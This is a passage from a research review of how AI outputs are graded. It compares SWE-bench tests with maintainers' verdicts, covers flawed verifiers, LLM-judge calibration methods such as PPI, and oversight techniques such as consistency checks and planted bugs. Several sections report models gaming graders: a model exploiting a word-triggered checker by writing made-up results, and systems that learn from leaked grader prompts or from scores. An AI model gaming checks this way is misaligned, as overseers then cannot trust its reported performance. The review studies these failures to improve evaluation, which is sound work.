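Giving the system all the questions simulates a perfect guess, which is unlikely in practice. The system did guess at least one by itself, about how much a court ordered Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson. Knowing the grader's prompts is a more realistic advantage, since researchers often publish them. In one TREC 2025 track, filtering sentences with the grader's prompt raised the automatic score for citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and the different versions of the system scored almost the same. In another track, where people checked the citations, scores for the team's methods ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The tasks differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the automatic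 scores may well have hidden differences that people would notice.

The blog post *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* calls nuggets an effective safeguard as long as AI doesn't write them. The experiment suggests that the nuggets must also be hard to guess and stay secret. *Insider Knowledge* recommends testing systems on platforms that hide both the nuggets and the prompts from developers. Even there, developers with unlimited submissions may learn from the scores alone, as Anthropic's agents could when a server graded their predictions.

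## Software tests compared with maintainers' verdicts

Maintainers, who decide which changes go into a software project, would reject many patches that pass the tests, partly because tests don't measure qualities such as readability and partly because the tests themselves have faults. Many researchers consider programming tests the strongest check of correctness available because they run the code, whereas search engine research increasingly relies on a language model for the labels that count as correct.

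### How a coding benchmark grades a patch

Each SWE-bench task is based on a change a developer made to an open-source project. An agent receives the project as it was before the change and a report of the problem, then writes a patch without seeing the developer's tests. The grader runs those tests, checks that the patch hasn't broken anything that worked before, and marks it as pass or fail without anyone reading it.

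*SWE-RM* was tested on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the vetted version of SWE-bench. According to *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks, flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject a valid solution, and discarded 68.3%. The 500 tasks came from the remainder.

### METR's first comparison

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compared tests with human review in two studies. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects. Each task had taken the original developers 20 minutes to four hours. The agent passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed one patch for each of 15 tasks to judge whether the project could merge it without substantial extra work. Four of the 15 patches had passed the tests, but the reviewers considered none of them ready to merge.

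| Problem found by reviewers | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or poor | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

One task called for a function that cuts out part of a text and treats an emoji as a single character. The agent's version passed all 26 tests and did the same thing as the developer's. But it was wordier, repeated unnecessary checks, and ignored an existing function that already counted the characters. It also lacked adequate tests and documentation. The reviewers estimated that fixing it would take 15 minutes.

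Four passing patches is a very small sample. Even if maintainers would merge half of all such patches, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that they would merge none of the four. The reviewers also weren't maintainers of the projects, and they didn't apply the same checklist to patches written by people.

### Would maintainers merge the patch?

METR (2026) corrected most of these weaknesses. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 tasks. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. METR did not tell the maintainers where any patch came from, and asked them to overlook missing tests.

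The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR reports the gap between tests and maintainers in two ways. The share of AI patches that passed the tests was 34.9 percentage points higher than the share the maintainers would merge. Dividing the maintainers' figure by 0.68, so that human patches score 100%, reduces the gap to 24.2 points. Together, the gaps imply that about 58% of the AI patches passed the tests and the maintainers would have merged about 23%. The merged share is roughly 39% of the AI patches that passed, compared with 68% for the human patches.

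In these figures, every patch that failed the tests counts as one the maintainers would reject. METR checked this assumption on 31 failing patches for 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests: poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to solve the reported problem. The last two are functional errors that the tests missed. These errors became more common from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even as more patches passed. Claude Opus 4's rejected patches more often had only quality problems. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

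METR also estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate.

| Model | Time horizon, graded by tests | Time horizon, graded by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
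| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The same model ranks first under both methods, but GPT-5 ranks second by the tests and ties for last by the maintainers' verdicts. The estimates are rough because most tasks are of similar length, so some of the reordering could be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the large drop for the four newer models.

The maintainers may have guessed which patches came from AI, and they may have recognized human patches that were already part of their projects. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey of code reviewers about changes that had already passed automated checks. For changes that only reorganize code, 146 respondents were less willing to accept an AI's work than a person's, and 21 were more willing. A similar bias among METR's maintainers would exaggerate the gap. The models also had only one attempt, whereas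 developers usually revise a patch after feedback, so METR's study measures patches as submitted, not the best the models could do.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and today's models are much stronger. The results give little idea of how the gap has changed since. Among the models studied, the gap seemed to widen by 9.6 points a year, but this trend was only weakly significant and mostly disappeared when METR included only the models that had led the field at release.

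### Faults in the tests

Zhang, Bai and colleagues built Veritas to generate verifiers, programs that decide whether an attempt at a task succeeded. To evaluate it they needed trustworthy labels, so they first audited the official verifiers of several benchmarks by running them on attempts whose correctness was already known. A verifier should pass a reference solution or a harmless variation on it, and fail an attempt that does nothing or a near miss, such as a correct solution with one step removed.

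| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Faults confirmed by running an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 accepted a wrong attempt or rejected a correct one |
| τ²-bench | 146 | 33 accepted a near miss; on 23 others, doing nothing earned full marks |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 gave full marks to a patch with a block of code missing |
| MCP-Atlas, graded by a model | 500 | 72 changed verdict on identical input; 47 rejected a correct paraphrase |
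| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 6 accepted a defective result |
| TB-Science 0.1 | 39 | 3 accepted a defective result |

Most of the faults made the grading too lenient. In one task from Agents' Last Exam, a statistical analysis of survival times still passed after the auditors replaced the times with random numbers. These counts measure how many tasks have a fault that a determined auditor can find, not how often ordinary attempts receive the wrong grade.

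In the same audit, SWE-bench Verified's tests consistently accepted the developer's patch and rejected the deliberately broken versions on 138 of 140 tasks. But agents make subtler mistakes than a deleted line. A separate project, SWE-ABS, wrote stronger tests for the benchmark. By the count in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), these stronger tests reject 18.6% of the 14,446 agent patches that had passed the original tests.

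Tests can also be too strict. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of the 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, which would be at least 16% of the whole benchmark. METR found only one such task in 27, but its sample was small and wasn't limited to problems that models often fail.

### A judge that missed broken code

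Using a language model to read the code avoids some faults of tests but introduces others. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) repeated an earlier evaluation of a small model on 421 short programming problems. One version of the model had been trained further with a larger model as its judge. The share of that version's answers that were not valid Python rose from 0.42% in the first run to 66.9% in the second, mostly because of an extra closing bracket, which stops a program from running. The judge's score fell only from 96.67% to 93.95%.

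The score hid much of the damage because it counted a problem as solved if the judge approved any one of 32 answers. The judge also approved 61% of the invalid answers, even though its prompt included a correct solution. Fetanat couldn't determine what had damaged the model's output. In a controlled check, he added a stray bracket to about 60% of the untrained model's answers, and the judge's 32-attempt score hardly changed. With one attempt per problem, the score fell from 84.0% to 69.2%.

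The tests gave the invalid programs no credit and clearly separated the damaged model from the original. But they could also fail a correct program, because many of the problems didn't state the function name that the tests would call. When Fetanat supplied the names and generated new answers, the share of these problems that the original model solved within 128 attempts rose from 12% to 79%.

### Random and systematic errors

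*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors and concludes that the type of error matters more than how often it happens. Errors are random if they are equally likely on all equally correct answers, and systematic if they depend on something else in the question or answer, such as the function's name.

Random errors in the tests make a good judge look less accurate than it is, but a judge trained on the results won't learn them, because no feature of a patch predicts them. If the errors are systematic, the judge will learn them. For example, if the tests always pass undocumented code, it will learn that documentation doesn't matter, and scoring it on more test results will not reveal the problem.

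Experiments that trained models directly with verifier rewards found a similar difference. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied systematic errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They altered a correct checker to accept any answer containing a chosen word, then used it to train models on sums with decimals.

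When the word was "Certainly", the model opened with it and usually still did the sum properly. Its accuracy levelled off at about 64%, compared with 86% under the correct checker. When the word was "python", the model wrote code-like text followed by a made-up result, and its accuracy fell below 1%. The checker's error rate before training would not have predicted this, because the model rarely used the word at first.

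A model can exploit only the errors it discovers. In another study in the review, faulty programming tests raised the training reward by 8 points without affecting accuracy on new problems. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, most used mathematics, and none trained coding agents on projects like those in SWE-bench. A judge trained on a fixed set of test results can learn the tests' systematic errors without searching for loopholes, and it can pass those errors on to any model trained to earn high scores from it.

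### Maintainers disagree, and tests can improve

Maintainers aren't a perfect standard either. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted. Merging a patch also doesn't prove that it works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged fixes that coding agents had written to make software faster. Nine produced no significant improvement or made performance worse. A measurement is better evidence than a maintainer's opinion on a question like speed.

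Inconsistent reviewing doesn't explain the whole gap, because the human patches went through the same review and did much better, but it does make the size of the gap uncertain. With only 47 human patches, the 68% acceptance rate has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the adjusted gap could be anywhere from 16 to 30 points on that basis alone. METR's adjustment also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accept one in ten bad patches, the share of passing patches that deserve merging falls from about 58% to 51%.

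The disagreement between the tests and the maintainers went beyond finishing touches. Maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. When METR counted AI patches that met this easier standard as successes, the results were much the same as before.

Better tests would close some of the gap. Formatting and test coverage were common problems in METR's first study, and programs can check both. Writing the tests carefully also helps. Four reviewers examined 50 bugs from the benchmark *SWE-sweep* (2026), and a majority of them found the hidden tests fair for every bug.

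Stricter tests can create new errors, however. Shen and colleagues studied 90 patches that had passed the original tests and classified 55 as wrong, largely on the basis of stricter tests. For 32 of those 55, the failing test checks behavior that the reported problem may not require. The stricter tests came from the developer's own fix, so a patch that solves the problem differently can fail them. Replacing the benchmark isn't a sure remedy either. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the successor to SWE-bench Verified, but The Decoder reports that OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after finding about 30% of the tasks flawed.

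### What a judge trained on tests inherits

Based on METR's averages, a judge that predicted test results perfectly would approve the 58 of every 100 AI patches that pass. Maintainers would merge 23 of those and reject 35. The judge would reject the other 42, and METR assumes maintainers would too. The judge would therefore agree with maintainers on 65 patches, while a judge that rejected everything would agree on 77. After METR's adjustment for inconsistent reviewing, the first judge would agree on about 76 and the second on about 67.

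The perfect predictor would still be useful, because it would discard 42 bad patches without losing any good ones. But it would give the same verdict to the 23 patches that maintainers want and the 35 they don't. An imperfect judge wouldn't necessarily do better. A judge that differed from the tests on 5% of these patches would differ from the maintainers on 30% to 40%, by the inequality for the three disagreement rates.

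*SWE-RM*, the judge trained on test results, raised one agent's success rate from 51.6% to 62.0% by choosing among its attempts. If maintainers accepted 39% of the passing patches both before and after, the gain in mergeable patches would be about 4 points instead of 10. The gain could be larger if well-written patches also pass tests more often, because the judge might then learn to prefer good code. METR's first study gives little reason to expect this, since passing patches had most problems other than core-function errors about as often as failing patches did, although only four patches in the study passed.

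## What a small sample of human labels can establish

METR's maintainers reviewed about 300 AI-written patches, and their verdicts revealed a gap that more test results could not have shown. People can't read everything a judge scores, but they can label an anchor set, a random sample of items that researchers use to check or correct the judge. A few hundred labels can correct a judge's average score but can't identify its individual mistakes. The reliability of the labels also limits how accurate the correction can be.

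### Choosing the sample

The anchor set has to come from the tasks the claim is about. Suppose developers want to know what share of a chatbot's legal answers lawyers would accept. A judge scores 10,000 answers, and lawyers label 200 of them. If the developers choose the 200 at random, the judge's average error on them is a fair estimate of its average error on all 10,000. If they choose short answers to save the lawyers time, they learn only how accurate the judge is on short answers, and it may be least accurate on long ones.

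The lawyers shouldn't see the judge's verdicts, because people who see a model's label first tend to accept it. The developers have to keep the anchor set separate from the examples they use to improve the judge. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) counts it as cheating even to look at a few disagreements and adjust the prompt. A judge adjusted this way will do better on the labeled items than on the rest, so the labels will understate its error.

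Humans label only part of some anchor sets. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), experts scored 15 of 54 code directories, and a model calibrated on their scores labeled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures mostly measure agreement with that model.

### Correcting the judge's average

The standard correction is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023. Let $J$ be the judge's verdict on an item and $H$ the human one, with 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". The judge scores $N$ items, and people label $n$ others that the judge also scores. The estimated human acceptance rate is

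$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (H_j - J_j)$$

The first term is the judge's average score on the large sample, and the second is the average human-minus-judge difference on the anchor set. If the judge accepts 80% of the large sample, and its acceptance rate on the anchor set is 10 percentage points higher than people's, the estimate is 70%. The judge's scores cancel out on average, since $E[J] + E[H] - E[J] = E[H]$, so a bad judge makes the estimate less precise without biasing it.

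The two samples are independent, so their variances add:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\text{Var}(J)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(H-J)}{n}$$

An estimate from human labels alone has variance $\text{Var}(H)/n$. When $N$ is large, adding the judge's verdicts lowers the variance if the difference between human and judge verdicts varies less than the human verdicts do.

Suppose people accept 70% of outputs, so $\text{Var}(H) = 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. The judge also accepts 70%, and it differs from people on 10% of items, half in each direction. The difference $H-J$ is then 1 on 5% of items, −1 on another 5% and 0 on the rest, which gives it a variance of 0.10. With $n = 200$ and $N = 10{,}000$:

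- people alone: $0.21/200 = 0.00105$
- people and judge: $0.21/10{,}000 + 0.10/200 = 0.000521$

Matching this precision with human labels alone would take $0.21/0.000521 \approx 403$ of them, about twice the 200 used here. Adding the judge's scores reduces the margin of error from 6.4 percentage points to 4.5. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels, so even if the judge scored a million outputs, the equivalent number of human labels would rise only to about 420.

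A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's contribution a weight between 0 and 1, which researchers estimate from the anchor set. With the best weight, the labels are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2(1-n/N)}$$

human labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. In the example $\rho^2$ is 0.58, the best weight is about 0.75, and the 200 labels do the work of about 464. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes another approach, building the judge's rates of true and false positives into the estimate.

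These methods correct an average, so the judge in the example still gets 10% of individual items wrong. If developers use its verdicts as a training reward, those errors remain in the reward. The correction also applies only to the model whose outputs people labeled, because a judge may overrate one model's outputs and underrate another's.

### Why high agreement isn't enough

Many researchers skip the correction. They report that a judge agrees well with people on a small sample, then analyze its raw scores as if people had given them. In Arawjo's simulations of five-point ratings, this practice was most likely to produce a false finding when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". This is probably because a more consistent judge's scores contain less noise to hide its bias, so even a small bias can look like a real difference.

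An example with real data uses 860 essays on four topics by US students learning English. Arawjo chose these topics because trained raters' scores were nearly equal across them. The judge's score for each essay was the average of six language models' scores. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the judge and the raters had a weighted kappa of 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Yet the judge's raw scores differed significantly between topics ($p = 0.0002$), mainly because the judge overrated essays about being busy. After PPI correction, the difference was no longer significant ($p = 0.31$).

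Across 300 random choices of which essays to label, the corrected analysis reported a false difference 3.7% of the time. The human labels alone were equally reliable on this measure, so the judge only improved precision. With the judge, 30 labels per topic gave about the same precision as 47 without it. The example doesn't show how common such false findings are, since the topics were selected to have no real difference.

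Arawjo's software, evalstats, applies the correction automatically but doesn't report corrected results for any condition (such as a model or topic in a comparison) with fewer than 15 human labels. The recommended minimum is 30. The judge should have a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4, and one below 0.2 isn't worth using. At 0.4, the human labels are worth about 1.5 times as many. For example, having the judge score 300 items adds the equivalent of only 17 labels to an anchor set of 30.

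A judge can agree with people on every item in a small sample and still disagree with them elsewhere. If it differs from people on 10% of all items, a random sample of 30 has about a 4% chance of showing no disagreement. PPI would then treat the judge as flawless. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to each condition, one that the judge scores slightly too high and one slightly too low, and disclosing them.

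### At most twice the labels

The saving is smallest for the newest models, which developers most want to evaluate. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 when the judge is correct at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. They also prove that no unbiased method using a random sample of labels can reduce the number of labels needed by more than a factor of $1/(1-\rho^2)$. Such a judge can therefore at most halve the number of human labels needed, however many outputs it scores.

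The limit applies if a judge that is right 90% of the time evaluates a model that succeeds 90% of the time, but not in the worked example, where the same judge evaluates a model that succeeds 70% of the time.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that people accept | 70% | 90% |
| Judge's agreement with people | 90% | 90% |
| Judge's rejections that are correct | 83% | 50% |
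| What 200 labels are worth with plain PPI | 403 | 177 |
| What 200 labels are worth with the best weight | 464 | 248 |

With the stronger model, plain PPI is worse than ignoring the judge, because the model rarely fails and the judge makes as many mistakes as the model has failures. Even if such a judge caught every failure, at least half of its rejections would be false alarms. A judge that agrees with people 90% of the time can still be worthless. If people accept 95% of outputs and a judge accepts a random 95%, they will agree about 90% of the time by chance.

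Dorner and colleagues checked how much judges could reduce the number of human labels needed on two benchmarks. On MMLU, the judge's own answers to exam questions replaced the answer key. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's choices between chatbot replies replaced those of experts. The largest possible reduction stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and on MMLU it was often far below two. The reduction was larger when the judge reported probabilities instead of a single answer. It then slightly exceeded a factor of two for another model weaker than the judge, but stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge.

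Without correction, a judge can also rank strong models wrongly. When Llama 3 70B, which answers 79% of MMLU questions correctly, supplied the answers for grading the ten best models, their order changed considerably. Soboroff described the same ceiling for search engines, where a system loses credit for being right when the labeling model is wrong. In the worst case, every model correctly answers all the questions that the judge does, and the ranking reverses completely.

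A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the evaluated model can save more human labels. If it makes half as many mistakes, the limit on the saving rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. This could happen when checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

### Giving the judge a correct answer

Supplying the correct answer is one way to make checking easier. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 difficult questions with full answers, then added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all the questions, and three people graded each of the 1,200 responses. The researchers then showed language model judges pairs of responses, one correct and one incorrect, and asked which was more correct. For each judge, they separated the questions it had answered correctly from the rest. The table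 gives the kappa for each group.

| Judge | Its own attempt at the question | No reference answer | Its own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Incorrect | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
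| Qwen 2.5 7B | Incorrect | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference answer, the judges agreed well with people only on questions the judges could answer themselves. Giving them a human-written answer restored most of the lost agreement. A judge's overall agreement without a reference answer therefore depends on how many questions in the sample it can answer, and a sample of easy questions will make it look reliable.

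The reference answer's correctness seems to matter more than who wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' kappa when grading single responses averaged 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answers. It fell to 0.46 with no reference and to 0.21 with a human answer edited to be wrong. People can therefore save time by checking a model's answer instead of writing their own. The check is necessary because 15 of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers that came with the MT-Bench questions were wrong or had faulty reasoning.

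The human graders saw the same reference answers as the judge, including any mistakes in them, which may account for some of the improvement. Krumdick and colleagues also left out the 14% of responses on which the graders reached no clear verdict, so the results cover the clearer cases.

Writing and checking each question and answer took about an hour. That work can be worthwhile because the same reference answer works for every model that answers the question, whereas an anchor label covers a single response. But reference answers only help on questions that have a correct answer.

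### Comparing the judge with another annotator

For open-ended tasks, researchers can ask whether a judge matches a group of people as well as another person would. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, provide a test that needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 randomly chosen items. It works as follows:

1. Set aside one annotator, $j$.
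2. On each item, measure how closely the judge's label matches the remaining annotators' labels, and how closely $j$'s label does.
3. Let $\rho_j^f$ be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as $j$, and $\rho_j^h$ the share on which $j$ does at least as well as the judge. Ties count toward both.
4. The judge beats $j$ if $\rho_j^f$ is significantly greater than $\rho_j^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the judge's lower cost.
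5. Repeat for every annotator. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose Ann and Ben call a comment rude, Cal calls it polite, and the judge calls it rude. With Cal set aside, the judge matches Ann and Ben while Cal matches neither, so the judge wins the item. With Ann set aside, the judge and Ann each match Ben but not Cal, so they tie.

Calderon and colleagues tried six language models with four ways of prompting on ten datasets. At least one combination passed on nine of the datasets, but a typical judge could still fail, because they tried many combinations on each one. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the idea to datasets in which different people labeled different items. It replaces one human label per item with the judge's and checks whether the labels still agree about as well as before. About 100 items are often enough. Language models passed in about half of the setups,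 and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

The allowance $\varepsilon$ means a judge can pass while being slightly worse than a person. The test is also easier if the annotators are careless or have unstable preferences, because they will match one another poorly and a mediocre judge may beat them. Passing shows that the judge could replace one of these annotators, which is useful if theirs is the judgment the developers want.

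### When more than one rating is reasonable

Raters may also disagree because an item has more than one defensible rating. For example, whether a comment is toxic can depend on the reader's culture. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual instruction to pick one answer hides this. It recommends asking each rater for a "response set" of every answer they consider reasonable.

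Suppose people consider both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable labels for each of 100 borderline comments, but choose "not toxic" when they have to pick one. Judge A also considers both labels reasonable, but picks "toxic". Judge B considers only "not toxic" reasonable. B's forced choices match people's on all 100 comments and A's match on none, even though only A shares their view of which labels are reasonable. If a website wanted to hide every comment a reader could reasonably find toxic and chose its judge by forced-choice agreement, it would choose B, which would hide none of these comments.

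Guerdan and colleagues tested the effect on toxicity ratings from five commercial language models. The judge selected by standard validation performed up to 34% worse than the one selected by their method. Existing evaluations generally record only forced choices, so the method needs a model of how people choose when they find two answers reasonable. Asking raters to mark every answer they find reasonable would make the comparison more convincing.

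PPI can't solve this problem, because it treats each human label as correct. It would adjust a judge's average to match people's forced choices, even where people found both answers reasonable and their labels don't show it.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

On some hard questions, no single expert knows the answer, but many experts can rule out a wrong one. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing what is wrong. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to use such judgments to measure a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

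Each of the $K$ options has its own specialist. For every question, the researchers pick one specialist at random and ask whether that option is correct. A "yes" gives the answer, and a "no" rules the option out. When a model is wrong, it has a $1/(K-1)$ chance of having picked the option that the specialist ruled out. If $q$ is the share of these questions on which the model avoids the ruled-out option, its accuracy is

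$$A = (K-1)q - (K-2)$$

With four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time has an accuracy of $3 \times 0.9 - 2 = 70\%$. These labels contain less information than full answers, so researchers need $1 + (K-2)/A$ times as many for the same precision, where $K$ is the number of options and $A$ is the model's accuracy. For this model, they need about 770 labels instead of 200 full answers.

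The formula requires the specialist to be chosen at random. A real hospital consults a cardiologist when heart disease seems likely, so the options its specialists rule out tend to be plausible. A model would wrongly choose those options more often than the formula assumes, and the formula would underestimate the model's accuracy. The method also needs a fixed list of options and specialists who are reliable about their own fields. It extends human supervision to questions that no single expert can answer, as long as experts can judge the parts.

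### Where people cannot judge

All these methods depend on the quality of the human labels. Suppose doctors would accept 50% of a model's medical answers, but patients accept 70% because they miss some of the errors. A judge that accepts the same answers as the doctors needs no correction. If patients label the anchor set, PPI will wrongly raise the judge's accurate estimate of medical quality from 50% to 70%. Labels from more patients would make the estimate more precise, but it would still measure what patients accept.

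In this case the developers can ask doctors to label the anchor set. They can't save much by collecting a huge number of patient labels and using a few doctors' labels to correct them. Dorner and colleagues point out that their limit applies to crowdworkers as well as AI judges. If the patients are less accurate than the model they are evaluating, adding their labels is at best as useful as doubling the number of doctors' labels.

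For some tasks, there may be no better-qualified people to ask. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that human labels may no longer be reliable ground truth in some settings. If nobody can tell a sound argument for releasing an AI system from a subtly flawed one, an anchor set can still measure how often people find such arguments convincing, but not how often those people are right.

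## Evidence for tasks that have no oracle

An anchor set needs people who can judge the answers. Where a task has no oracle and few such people, researchers can still check a judge's consistency, plant errors for it to find, compare it with other judges, try the whole method on a task with hidden answers, or wait to see what happens when someone acts on its verdicts. A bad judge can fail any of these tests, but it can pass some much more easily than others.

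### Consistency tests

In software engineering, the oracle problem is the difficulty of telling whether a program's output is right. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveys ways around it and concludes that when none is adequate, testers have to rely on a person who knows what the program should do.

Metamorphic testing, which dates from 1998, is one way to test a program without an oracle. It checks how the program's outputs relate to one another instead of checking each one against a known answer. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) gives the example of squaring, where a number and its negative must have the same square. A tester can check this without knowing the square, and can use one such relation to check millions of inputs. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) suggests testing a program that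 labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative by replacing a word with a synonym, which should leave the label unchanged.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, apply the idea to decisions that people can't grade. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup. Argentina must get through the group stage to win, so the model should give that at least a 50% chance. If it doesn't, at least one forecast is wrong, although nobody yet knows which.

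They tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that plays chess far better than people. It rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), and each change in the table should leave the rating about the same.

| Change to the position | Positions tested | Rating moved by more than 0.05 | Rating moved by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or mirror a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
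| Play the program's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | Under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare but could be severe. In a position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's winning chances at 68% and recommended a move, but its estimate fell to 0% once that move was played. A targeted search for contradictions found up to nine times more than random sampling. Even a very strong chess program can therefore fail these tests, and a useless program that called every position a draw would pass them because it would never contradict itself.

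*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* applies similar tests to language model judges with a suite called SAGE. For each of 650 questions, a judge compares six answers two at a time, in both orders, which makes 30 verdicts. The first score is the share of pairs that get conflicting verdicts in the two orders. The second is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all 30 to fit a single ranking. When one model had written all six answers, the most consistent of the 13 judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, contradicted itself on 25% of pairs, and an average of 4.1 of its 30 verdicts would have had to change. If the answers have a correct ranking, at least 14% of its verdicts were wrong. The share could be much higher, since neither score detects mistakes the judge makes consistently.

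Across the 13 judges, both SAGE scores had a correlation of almost 0.9 with error rates on questions that had reference labels. This is less reassuring than it looks because the judges ranged from a small Llama model to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and almost any measure that improves with general ability would correlate highly across that range. The reference labels also came from RewardBench 2, which tests accuracy, so anyone who uses SAGE to choose a judge of essays is again relying on results from questions with right answers.

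The same study tested 20 graduate students on a sample of 50 questions, found conflicting verdicts on 33% of the harder pairs, and takes this as evidence that human labels are unreliable. But different students judged the two orders of each pair, so the 33% includes ordinary differences of opinion, whereas each model judged both orders. A fair comparison would show the same person both orders, some weeks apart.

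Researchers can also use a consistency test to check for a particular bias, for example by padding an answer with sentences that add nothing and checking that the judge doesn't rate it higher. *SANE* (2026) automates metamorphic testing for language model judges. The tests only catch biases that someone has thought to look for, and some of the rules are debatable, because a sentence that looks like padding to one reader may help another. Fluri and colleagues mostly avoid debatable rules by using ones that must always hold.

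### Planted errors

Researchers can create a known answer for almost any task by adding an error to a good response. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI to train and test CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that comments on code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. The researchers also asked them to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

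CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than contractors who reviewed the same code. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example. Knowing where the bug was also made the critiques easier to grade. Raters agreed much more often about whether a critique mentioned a particular bug than about which critique was better overall.

McAleese and colleagues also tested CriticGPT on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made and a contractor had already caught. The planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to find. Most of CriticGPT's training data contained planted bugs, and it learned not to report kinds of error that were rare among them. A test on new planted bugs would miss this weakness, because they come from the same source as the training data. On the natural bugs, people still preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human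 ones 63% of the time, but CriticGPT reported more imaginary problems than people did. Neither set contained natural bugs that nobody had noticed, which are the ones a judge would be most useful for finding.

An estimate of how many errors a critic missed depends on how closely the planted errors resemble natural ones. Suppose a critic finds 80 of 100 planted errors in a set of reports, along with 40 errors that were already there. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the reports originally contained about 50 errors, and the critic missed about 10. If the critic finds only half of the natural errors, the reports originally contained 80, and it missed 40.

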